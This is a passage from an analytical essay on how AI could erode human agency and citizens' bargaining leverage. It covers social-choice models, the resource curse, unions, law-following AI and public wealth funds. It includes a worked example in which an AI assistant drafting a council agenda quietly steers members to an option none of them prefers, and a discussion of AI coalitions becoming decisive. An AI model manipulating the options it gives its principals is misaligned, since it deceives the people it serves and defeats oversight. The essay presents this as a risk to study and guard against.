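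This saves the experts a lot of time. But an expert in the cafeteria might have said that the whole proposal was a bad idea, or mentioned something she had never written down. The editor can correct the draft but may have no way of noticing that such comments are missing.

### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to describe this kind of loss. The model starts from decisive coalitions, which are groups that get their way if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. In a committee of three people that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition.

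One way people can lose control of such a committee is by being removed from it. If only one of the three members stays, she decides alone, whereas a decision used to need two people. Another way is for AI systems to join the committee. If two AI systems join the three people, a majority needs three votes. Ten different three-member coalitions can then win a vote. Only one of them consists entirely of people, and three consist of one person and both AI systems.

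Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The end point of their model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consisted of AI systems, people would probably struggle to regain control. Boudreaux gave three reasons in a RAND Q&A. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive.

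The remaining route is agenda control, which means shaping an outcome by choosing which options the decision-maker sees. The AI system doesn't need a vote to do this, so a law could reserve every seat on the committee for a person without preventing it.

### How to lose a vote that only people cast

Suppose a three-member town council committee has to decide what to build on an empty site. An AI assistant prepares the agenda, and someone has told it to keep costs down. The cheapest option is a small library. The members rank the options as follows.

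| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Large library | Small library | Car park | Sports hall |
| Ben | Sports hall | Large library | Small library | Car park |
| Cleo | Car park | Sports hall | Large library | Small library |

Ana, Ben and Cleo all prefer the large library to the small one. The assistant proposes to compare the options two at a time, with the winner going on to the next round, which sounds fair. It first puts the large library against the sports hall, and Ben and Cleo vote for the sports hall. The car park then beats the sports hall because Ana and Cleo prefer it. In the last round, Ana and Ben choose the small library over the car park.

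The committee has now approved a small library that every member likes less than the large one it rejected an hour earlier. People cast all nine votes, and nobody overrode or misled them. An auditor who checked only who could win a vote would find that any two members still could, and would report no loss of human control.

The trick works because each member votes for whichever of the two options she likes better, without thinking ahead. If Cleo knew the whole agenda and everyone's preferences, she would see that a win for the car park leads to the small library, her last choice. So she would vote for the sports hall in the second round, and it would win that round and the final vote.

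Economists and political scientists have studied how much this kind of foresight helps. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a body of theory in which an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial power over people who vote sincerely and considerably less over people who vote strategically. But that theory assumed one special type of agenda. The agenda setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, under the wider range of agendas that parliaments use.

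An agenda setter is stronger still if it can choose each proposal as the process unfolds. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models such a setter without a vote and concludes that it gains "dictatorial power" if preferences are manipulable. Roughly, preferences are manipulable if the setter can always find another proposal that both it and a majority prefer, until it reaches its favourite. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Human chairs rarely know that much, but an AI assistant that had read years of the members' emails and votes might come fairly close.

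The assistant could also do something much simpler and list only the car park and the small library. Foresight doesn't help the members here, because they can't vote for a building that nobody has mentioned. In the RAND Q&A, Boudreaux said that agenda control would be practically invisible for this reason.

Somebody always has to shorten the list of options, so forbidding it can't be the answer. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a club whose members had to choose a fleet by majority vote at a single meeting, after earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Human chairs and civil servants have always had this power to narrow the choices. AI could change how many committees depend on the same few systems for their options, and how many people still know enough to say that something is missing.

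### Remedies

Limits on caseloads are the most obvious remedy. Capping an officer at 80 benefit claims a day would give her six minutes for each. Compliance would be easy to check, because the system records how many cases she closes. Employers would fight the cap because it would be expensive. It also would not cure automation bias, because she could still accept the machine's recommendation without questioning it.

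Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice addresses the bias more directly. It also has the best experimental support of the remedies here, since Green cites studies in which people worked better with an algorithm when they first had to commit to a preliminary answer. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he would tend to accept whatever it gave him.

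But the officer has to do the whole job first, which removes most of the time saved. As a compromise, the agency could hide the advice from her in a random sample of cases. Working through 20 of her 400 cases that way, at six minutes each, would take two hours and leave about 57 seconds for each of the others. The sample would keep her in practice and show how often she and the system disagree, but her other reviews would get slightly worse unless the agency also cut her caseload.

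Agencies could test reviewers by planting errors. A supervisor would add recommendations she knows are wrong to an officer's queue, count how many the officer catches, and withdraw the rest before they affect anyone. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the supervisor planted eight errors a day for 20 working days and the officer caught 40 of the 160, the agency would know that the officer's review stops about a quarter of such mistakes. Green wants agencies to collect this kind of evidence, which is much more useful than knowing that the officer was present. But supervisors can only plant errors they have thought of, and a capable AI system may make subtler ones.

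Publishing override rates takes less work than testing officers with planted errors, and Boudreaux counts the rates among the trends worth watching. Green wants agencies to track overrides too, for example to check for racial disparities. But the rate is easy to misread. Suppose the system makes 8 mistakes in 400 recommendations, and the officer corrects 4 of them but also reverses 12 good recommendations. Her override rate is 4%, which looks healthy, but she has doubled the number of mistakes from 8 to 16. A falling rate could mean either that the system has improved or that she has stopped challenging it. If a regulator set a minimum rate, she could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. The public would learn much more from override rates if agencies published them alongside the results of the planted-error tests.

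Regular practice without AI is meant to keep people able to take decisions back from it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. An agency could switch off its AI system for one day a month and see how many claims its staff could still process correctly. Mitchell argued to CBS News for "strategic friction", deliberately keeping people involved at certain steps so that they notice things they would otherwise miss. Both proposals are reasonable, but they are supported more by argument than by trials, and firms under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut the practice days first.

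These measures do little about agenda control, because they check how people respond to the options they are given. A committee needs some options from outside the system that prepares its agenda, such as from its own staff, residents or an AI system made by a different company. A second AI system is the weakest of these sources if its developers trained it in much the same way as the first, since it may leave out the same options. Publishing the options that the assistant discarded, with its reasons, would also help, although a list of several hundred thousand fleets would be too long for most people to use.

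Members should also be able to add their own proposals. If Ana could move at the end of the meeting to replace the small library with the large one, she would win by three votes to none. Ben and Cleo would then want to bring back the sports hall, which beats the large library, and the committee could keep replacing one plan with another without end. It would need a rule about when to stop, and whoever wrote that rule, or asked an AI assistant to draft it, would have some control over what gets built.

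## Keeping citizens' bargaining leverage over states and employers

Even an official with plenty of time and good information can decide against the public if she faces no consequences for it. People who want a say therefore also need bargaining leverage, which they get from having something to withhold.

### What people can withhold

Labour is the most familiar example. Suppose a strike costs a firm $1 million a day in lost profit and its staff $200,000 a day in lost wages. The firm would concede up to $10 million to avoid a ten-day strike. If AI systems can keep 90% of the business going, the same strike costs the firm only $1 million, so it will concede no more than that. The staff still lose $2 million in wages, twice what the firm loses.

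Partial automation can increase some workers' leverage for a while. If machines do everything at a container port except fasten the containers to the deck, the few hundred people who do that can stop the port by themselves. But they have no particular reason to use their leverage for anyone else, and their employer has a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

Taxpayers have leverage over a government because they can work less, hide income or move abroad. Few can simply refuse to pay, because employers usually deduct income tax from wages. A government worries about losing their taxes only as long as it depends on them rather than on taxes from a few AI companies.

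Rulers also need people to fight for them and obey them. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 residents, and relied on even more informers. The employees all needed pay, and any of them could have refused an order or leaked a file. AI systems that monitor phone calls and messages could do much of this work far more cheaply, and autonomous drones could replace many soldiers.

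As these other kinds of leverage weaken, so does the vote, because a ruler has less to fear from ignoring an election.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI can do most work. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

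Drago and Laine's reasoning is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about implicit influence, but they apply it to well-paid staff as well. They argue that technology companies offer free meals and laundry because their engineers could otherwise go to a competitor. Once AI does the engineers' work, companies will no longer need to offer these perks, and public schools will eventually disappear for the same reason. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that this may be true, but they think nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

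*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will begin displacing workers quietly, through what it calls "pyramid replacement". A large firm first hires fewer junior staff, then stops hiring them, and then cuts jobs at progressively higher levels until only the top executives remain. The early stages would be awkward for unions, which can call a strike over dismissals but have no way to organise people whom the firm never hired.

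Their model for the end result is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by rents such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Under a widely used definition that *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) attributes to Hazem Beblawi, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to generate it. A country whose AI companies sold services to the rest of the world and paid heavy taxes would fit this definition fairly closely.

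Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from company taxes. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies and their biggest customers reached shares like oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

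### Does oil money weaken democracy?

The comparison is useful only if rents make governments less answerable. Ross tested this with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its oil wealth by the value of its fuel exports relative to GDP. He estimated how this wealth affected the score five years later, after accounting for income, OECD membership, the Muslim share of the population, the year and the state's earlier score.

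A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many people and produces little rent, so this difference fits the idea that governments become less answerable when their money comes from an industry that needs few workers. That makes it relevant to the comparison with AI.

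The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross calculated the effect of discovering an oil field worth $10 billion a year on a country of 20 million people with no oil exports. The country would lose 0.93 points in five years if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

He considered three explanations, which could all be true. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people demand a say. It can also pay for stronger security forces. Growth from oil may not give people the education and specialised jobs that help them organise and bargain. All three could apply to AI.

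But Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. The same was true of most of his other variables. So oil states could still have been less democratic for some older reason, such as their colonial history.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected mainly that lasting differences between countries could explain the apparent resource curse. To rule this out, they collected data going back to 1800 and followed each country over time. They found no resource curse, and judged that 45 of the 53 states that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

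Three years later, Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but they found a strong curse from about 1980. Most of the earlier years provide little evidence either way, because only four countries produced significant amounts of oil as late as 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

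From 1940 to 1980, countries with significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the others did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The gap was fivefold when Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant production from $100 to $500 of oil per person a year. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 states without comparing them to states without such wealth. Many oil states had become more democratic, but less so and more slowly than other states.

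The later finding seems more convincing than either of the earlier ones. A little suspicion is reasonable when a researcher defends a disputed finding by splitting the data in two, but the nationalisations are a good independent reason to split the data there, and the result held under the stricter method and for any break between 1982 and 1990. The later finding also fits the theory better, since a rent can make a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government collects it.

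Oil helps autocracies survive, and *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) describes the evidence for this as robust. The question that matters most for AI is whether rents also destroy existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

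Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and both later had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

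Eibl and Hertog attribute much of this kind of difference to fear. Rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states, even if they don't need anyone's taxes. This is encouraging because it means people can keep some leverage after losing their economic value. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help much with AI. A ruler who gives in to a threat can go back to repression later, and one with automated surveillance and cheap drones might never face a serious threat.

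### A tax experiment in Congo

If rents make citizens less demanding, taxes should make them more so, but this doesn't seem to happen everywhere. Historians have argued that kings in early modern England and France who wanted more tax had to tolerate demands for representation. Ross, however, quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who thought that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts rather than pressure for democracy.

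History is a poor test of whether taxation gives citizens leverage over the state, because governments choose whom to tax. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) provides a better test from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched the first citywide property tax campaign there and randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit. For most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax.

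Elections in Congo had been put off indefinitely, so Weigel could not study voting. As he explained in a post for the World Bank, he also distrusted surveys of political engagement. He and the government instead gave residents real opportunities to attend a town hall meeting and submit an evaluation of the government.

The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. Weigel estimated that participating cost the average citizen about a day's household income, and that people in the taxed neighbourhoods spent 43% more on it than people in the other neighbourhoods.

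This is good evidence that taxes can make people demand more from a government. ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in developing countries, notes that case studies, cross-country comparisons and survey experiments support the same conclusion. But it isn't clear that people came because they felt the government owed them something for their money. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also began to believe that the government had more revenue and lost less of it to leakage, so they may have come because they thought complaining was more likely to work.

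The experiment also tested a new tax in a place where almost nobody paid one, so voters in Denmark or Canada might not lose interest in politics if taxes on AI companies replaced their own. Attendance at meetings doesn't show whether citizens get what they ask for. A government that needs its citizens' money has a reason to listen to them, and even if attendance stayed high, it would lose that reason once it no longer needed the money.

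### Norway, and where AI differs from oil

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It has a great deal of oil but is a healthy democracy, and it puts its oil money into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine credit this to good government alone. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil it had already been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press.

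A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove anything about institutions. The objection is fair, although Masi and Ricciuti's study of more countries also suggests that institutions matter. Norway at least shows that a democracy can receive enormous rents without collapsing, and that it helps to have the institutions in place before the rents arrive.

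We can learn less from Norway about what happens when nobody needs the citizens, because its government still needs them. About 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff the country's hospitals, police and army. If a Norwegian government had tried to keep the oil money for itself, citizens could have stopped working.

AI could therefore be worse than oil for citizens' bargaining leverage. An oil state still needs engineers, clerks and soldiers, and its leaders know the oil will run out, which gives them some reason to educate people for other work. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving and to replace the soldiers and clerks.

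The comparison with oil may be too gloomy in other respects. People can't refine crude oil at home, but they already use AI to write contracts and check medical bills. AI may also produce smaller rents than oil. If ten companies sell equally good systems, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run one, and most of the gain goes to customers. A government could then collect little rent from AI and would have to keep taxing what people buy or own.

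Who collects the rent also matters. Oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies kept the money. If AI companies keep most of the money from AI, the obvious danger is that they become too powerful, and data on oil-rich governments provide little evidence about that. A country that buys all its AI from abroad might be worst off, because it would have fewer wages to tax and no AI companies to tax instead.

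### Why elites gave people the vote

Even if the owners of AI were so rich that looking after everyone would cost them very little, their promise to do so would face a commitment problem. A promise isn't credible if the person who makes it will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to punish her.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites in most Western countries let more people vote to prevent unrest and revolution. The elites could have offered the poor money and kept political power for themselves, but this would not have guaranteed that the payments would continue. They therefore had to change who would make future decisions.

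In a simple example with invented numbers, a small elite owns everything in a country, and the workers could overthrow it only in the one year in five when the army is weak. A revolution would give the workers $30 million a year from then on. The elite offers them $50 million now and promises the same every year.

The workers would be much better off with this deal if they could trust it. But in a year when the army is strong, the elite can keep the money without consequences. So after this year, the workers should expect to get $50 million only one year in five, or $10 million a year on average. Over twenty years the offer is worth $240 million and a revolution is worth $600 million, so they should revolt.

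If the elite instead give the workers the vote, and the workers vote themselves $35 million a year, the workers get $700 million over the same period. The workers accept, and the elite keep the rest of their property.

The vote protects citizens only because it is hard to take away again. If abolishing elections would save the elite $700 million but provoke strikes and mutinies costing them $1 billion, they will leave elections alone. If automated factories and police reduce that cost to $300 million, the elite have a reason to abolish elections.

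Fear of revolution can't explain every extension of the vote. Women in New Zealand won it in 1893 without threatening revolution, and parties have sometimes extended the vote to people whose support they hoped to win. But the commitment problem can be real even if the theory doesn't explain every case. An AI company that promises to share its profits in twenty years is in much the same position as the elite in a year when the army is strong.

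People who want lasting rights should therefore demand them while strikes and mutinies can still hurt the states and employers that refuse. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about agreements to share power. Somebody must also be able to enforce those rights after strikes and mutinies have lost their force, and most of the available measures would be hard to enforce by then.

### Union contracts that restrict automation

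In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days. In February 2025 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a contract that runs through September 2030 and raises wages by about 62% over six years. The contract also bans fully automated terminals and equipment, and ties new semi-automated cranes to staffing guarantees.

The dockworkers won the contract through their ability to stop the ports, and the contract preserves that ability. Only the port employers had to agree to it, so it was much quicker to get than a law, and the union can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. Drago and Laine list union pressure among the things that could slow automation.

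Ports are close to ideal for preserving workers' bargaining leverage, because an employer can't move the port of New York to another country. A firm whose staff all work on computers can shut an office and buy the same service from a competitor with no union. Even at the docks, customers can send some of their cargo through automated ports elsewhere if avoiding automation gets too expensive.

The larger problem will come when the contract expires. If driverless cranes are much better by 2030, employers will have more to gain from ending the ban. A strike could still hurt them badly because the ban has kept people at the controls, but they might accept one long strike to avoid ever facing another. A union can delay that decision, though each delay increases what employers stand to gain from ending the ban.

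Unions could also negotiate compensation for accepting automation while employers still need their consent. US West Coast dockworkers did this in 1960, when they accepted new machinery in return for guaranteed pay and better retirement benefits. A union making such a deal today might ask for shares in the company, which don't lose their value when the staff leave. This would help its members but not the young people the company would otherwise have hired.

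### AI that makes workers more useful

Drago and Laine rely mainly on technology. They want developers to build AI that makes people better at their jobs instead of replacing them, and to give users control of it. They argue that if states and companies still need people, they will still have a reason to look after them, whatever the law requires.

In the short run, preserving citizens' bargaining leverage means giving them better tools, and cheap models that a small business can adapt to its own expertise and run on its own computers. Price matters because a system that did a highly skilled job for $20,000 a year would be a bargain for a company replacing a $100,000 employee, but most employees couldn't afford one to compete with the company.

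For the longer run, Drago and Laine imagine AI systems that each work for one person and rely on her judgement, taste and local knowledge. She would earn the income, and the government would tax her instead of her AI system. This would preserve her leverage as both a worker and a taxpayer.

This can begin without new laws, but it needs developers, employers and governments to cooperate. Developers would have to build tools that assist workers even where AI that replaces them would sell better, and employers would have to buy those tools. Governments would have to let capable models spread widely, despite the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. Drago and Laine want heavy investment in defences such as screening DNA orders, so that governments have less reason to restrict access to AI. Forethought also wants many parties to keep access to the best systems, and data centres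 to be spread across the democratic countries.

The approach stops working when the person no longer adds anything. Suppose an accountant's AI system has learned how she handles difficult clients. As long as her judgement keeps changing with experience, a company has to keep paying her for it. But if the company can copy her judgement from a few thousand past decisions, it needs to pay her only once. After that, the income from her AI system is a return on property, and she has no more leverage than any other small shareholder.

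Drago and Laine admit that augmentation is only a temporary solution, but they don't see that as a reason to reject it. If people stayed useful for a few more years, they would have time to acquire property and organise. This seems right, provided the benefits reach many people. Drago and Laine also concede that AI tools may help the most talented workers most, and a government that needed only a few thousand brilliant people could look after them and neglect everyone else.

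### Soldiers and machines that refuse

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power and planned to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack it, and the coup collapsed within days. Some countries have made this kind of refusal a duty. German law, for instance, forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime.

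Law-following AI would extend to machines the duty to refuse illegal orders. Developers would build this duty into the AI systems that a government uses, especially in its army and police. A drone would not fire on peaceful protesters, and the software that runs a ministry would stop working for a president who refused to leave office after losing an election. This would preserve the leverage that people have through disobedience, although machines would be disobeying in their place.

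A head of government has little reason to want an army that might refuse his orders. The legislature could require military AI systems to refuse illegal orders as a condition of the military budget, and the companies that build the systems could refuse to supply them on any other terms. Generals would object that a system that checks whether its orders are legal could lose a battle to one that doesn't. The requirement would be easier to introduce first in police work and other domestic uses, where there is no enemy to keep up with and where a coup would have to take place.

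Machines that refuse orders could still protect people after their labour had lost its value, when a strike no longer would. But a hundred thousand drones may run on the same model, so whoever can alter that model controls all of them, whereas no commander can change the minds of that many soldiers overnight, because each soldier decides individually.

The rules about who may alter a military AI model are at least as important as the model's training. A country could require a court and a legislative committee to approve each update along with the defence ministry, and could buy its systems from several companies so that no single change affected them all. Requiring these approvals would slow urgent repairs. It would also require inspectors who could tell whether an update did only what the ministry claimed, and who did not rely on the ministry for information.

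Drones that refuse illegal orders also don't protect citizens if the law itself changes. They would enforce a properly enacted law that abolished pensions, and perhaps one that abolished elections.

### Entrenchment

Entrenchment makes some rules harder to repeal than an ordinary law, usually by putting them in a constitution. In the United States, an amendment normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so opponents in 13 states can block one. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids amending some principles, including human dignity and democracy.

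An entrenched right lets a minority block a change by withholding its consent. This leverage doesn't come from anyone's labour. People could use it to protect free elections, a ban on AI systems holding public office, or a guaranteed share of what AI produces.

But the same high threshold makes the right hard to establish. Congress sent the most recent amendment to the US Constitution to the states in 1789, and they did not finish ratifying it until 1992. A campaign that began now would need support from many politicians who see no urgent problem, and from some whose donors would lose money.

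A threshold also fails if one side can reach it alone. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's alliance won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in parliament. That was enough to replace the constitution, which the alliance did the next year without needing any opposition votes. Requiring approval by two successive parliaments, or by a referendum as well as parliament, makes this harder.

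Entrenchment also risks making the wrong things permanent. A rule written in 2027 about what AI systems may do might be useless or harmful ten years later, so it seems wiser to entrench who gets to decide than detailed limits on the technology. The owners of AI companies can use entrenchment too. If they persuaded a country to put a ban on taxing AI profits in its constitution, citizens would need a supermajority to undo it, at a time when they had little else to bargain with.

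A constitution depends on officials to enforce it. A court may rule that a law is invalid, but the ruling matters only if officials act on it, and they do so partly because they would face trouble from colleagues and the public if they didn't. Once a ruler can replace those officials with machines that obey him, he can ignore the court.

Drago and Laine think for similar reasons that institutional reform alone would not be stable. The intelligence curse could weaken people while they were still campaigning for reforms, and there would still be incentives to undermine those reforms afterwards. So they want technology to keep people useful, with stronger democratic institutions as a complement.

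Drago and Laine expect people's economic usefulness to run out eventually, and they think strong democratic institutions will matter more as it does. Their plan therefore eventually relies on institutions surviving without the leverage that labour gives citizens, which they say the curse makes unlikely. The plan might give people time to strengthen those institutions, but the institutions would still have to survive once that leverage is gone.

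Entrenchment and law-following AI would protect citizens' leverage better together than either could alone. If AI systems refused unconstitutional orders, and changing either the systems or the constitution required the agreement of several independent bodies, a ruler who wanted to abolish elections would again need the consent of many people, even if machines could do all their work.

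## Sharing the wealth that AI produces

If AI systems did most of the work, people would need an income that didn't come from a job, even if their voting rights were secure. A government could tax AI and hand out the money. It could instead own part of the industry through a public wealth fund, an investment fund whose returns go to the state budget or directly to citizens. People could also own shares in their own names, and AI companies could promise to give away some of their profits. These options differ a lot in who can stop the payments.

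| Channel | Where the money comes from | Who controls it | When it starts | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes and cash transfers | Taxes on spending, capital or AI use | The legislature | Within weeks of a new law | Any later legislature |
| Public wealth fund | Returns on assets the state owns | The fund's managers and whoever appoints them | Once the fund has enough assets | The legislature, unless a constitution protects the payments |
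| Capital held by individuals | Returns on a person's own shares | The owner | When the shares pay dividends or the owner sells some | The owner, by selling everything, or a government that confiscates property |
| Company pledges | Profits above a level set in advance | The company or a body it names | If profits ever reach that level | The company, unless somebody can enforce the pledge |

### Taxes and cash transfers

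Cash transfers can start quickly, but they are also easy to stop. In late March 2020 the US Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and the first ones reached bank accounts about two weeks later. In 2021 Congress turned a tax credit for parents into monthly payments of up to $300 per child, which reached the families of about 60 million children. The law covered only that year, so ending the payments required no vote, and Congress let them lapse. Partly as a result, child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, on the measure that counts such payments as income.

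A government that relies on taxing wages would also run short of money just as more people needed help. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, suggest that the best replacement depends on whether the consumers are people or AI systems. According to Anthropic's summary of their work in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a tax on the tokens sold to end users might suit an economy in which people are still the main consumers. (Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies bill for.) Once AI systems themselves use a large part of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might raise more.

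If people's spending is 60% of output, a 20% tax on it raises 12% of output. If their spending falls to 2% of output, the same tax raises 0.4%. Revenue from a value-added tax, which nearly every rich country except the United States already has, would shrink in the same way.

Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing hardware would distort investment, but they think it could become the only way left to collect some of the windfall from AI. A country that taxed hardware on its own would also risk driving its data centres abroad. The tax specialist David Gamage proposes dividing a multinational's taxable profit among countries according to where its customers are, so that the company gains less by moving. This should work as long as the customers are mostly people, because a customer that is an automated firm could move as easily as its supplier.

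AI companies have proposed such taxes themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a paper suggesting higher taxes on rich people's capital gains, taxes on companies' lasting profits from AI and some way to tax automated work, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". To its credit, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says that taxes on tokens and computing power deserve serious study even though it would have to pay them, but this is far from supporting a particular rate. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants a levy on AI firms to support the workers they displace, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

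In June 2026, Anthropic tied its policy recommendations to the US unemployment rate, which was then 4.3% (Fortune, 2026). Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends training grants, wage insurance and wider use of investment accounts if unemployment reaches about 5%. At 10%, it would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance. It reserves basic income, sovereign wealth funds and schemes that share company equity for "unprecedented" unemployment, where Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers.

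This order makes sense for relieving hardship, because most people don't need a basic income while they have jobs. But it is poor for preserving influence, because people would be asking for the largest and most permanent transfers when they had the least to bargain with.

### How large a public fund would have to be

A public wealth fund has to be enormous to replace anyone's wages. The amount it can pay follows from a short formula:

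yearly dividend per person = fund value × payout rate ÷ population

A $10 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year to 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, would give each person about $1,180 a year. To pay each person $12,000 a year, the fund would need about $102 trillion, far more than the value of all the shares on American stock exchanges. Paying the same amount out of taxes would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly four-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025.

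A slower transition would give a fund time to grow. Suppose the US government saved 1% of GDP, about $300 billion a year, and earned 7% a year after inflation. After ten years, the length of the delay in *AI 2040*, the fund would hold about $4.1 trillion and could pay each person about $490 a year. After twenty years it would hold about $12.3 trillion and could pay each person about $1,450 a year. AI companies might grow much faster than 7% a year, which would help a fund that already owned shares in them. But a government that wants a large fund soon will probably have to put in valuable assets at the start, because savings would build up too slowly.

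OpenAI's April paper proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund would get its money. Funding is the main difficulty, because the fund would need very large holdings to pay each citizen much. A 5% stake in Anthropic, for example, would add only about $5.70 a year to each American's dividend at a 4% payout, using the $965 billion valuation reported in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

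### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would require every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to give the public half of its stock in a one-time transfer. A company with other lines of business would first have to separate out its AI business, so that the public's stake was in that business. According to the think tank American Action Forum, the bill would override company bylaws on issuing new shares and disregard shares that a company had bought back. It would cover data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI services.

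In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that a 5% dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. The formula gives a similar figure, about $1,030.

It is less clear where the cash would come from. TAG24 reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money, so neither seemed likely to pay dividends soon. If none of the companies paid dividends, the fund could raise the 5% for the cheques only by selling 5% of its shares each year, along with the votes they carry. The public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

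Sanders told AP that "we're not going to lose any money" even if the AI bubble bursts. He is right in the sense that taxpayers would not have bought the shares. But if the companies lost half their value, a 5% dividend would also fall by half, and people who relied on it would feel that they had lost money.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would control the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the shares to block decisions they thought would hurt the public. Seven people would therefore control half the stock of every large AI company, including companies that are supposed to compete with each other. Critics cited by TAG24 point out that Norway's fund, which Sanders holds up as a model, owns at most 10% of any public company. That limit suits a government that wants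 returns from companies without running them, but Sanders wants the public to have a say in how AI companies behave.

The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has become a large shareholder without creating a fund. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, at a total cost of around $30 billion. The government paid $8.9 billion for its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion, or about $120 per American. By December 2026 officials were discussing a stake in Nvidia but had made no formal approach, according to The Capitalist's *Trump's plan for the US to take a stake in Nvidia*.

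The government owns these shares, but ownership doesn't require it to pay anyone a dividend. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. A president can also use a stake to pressure a company, which increases his power more than anyone else's.

### Shares in people's own names

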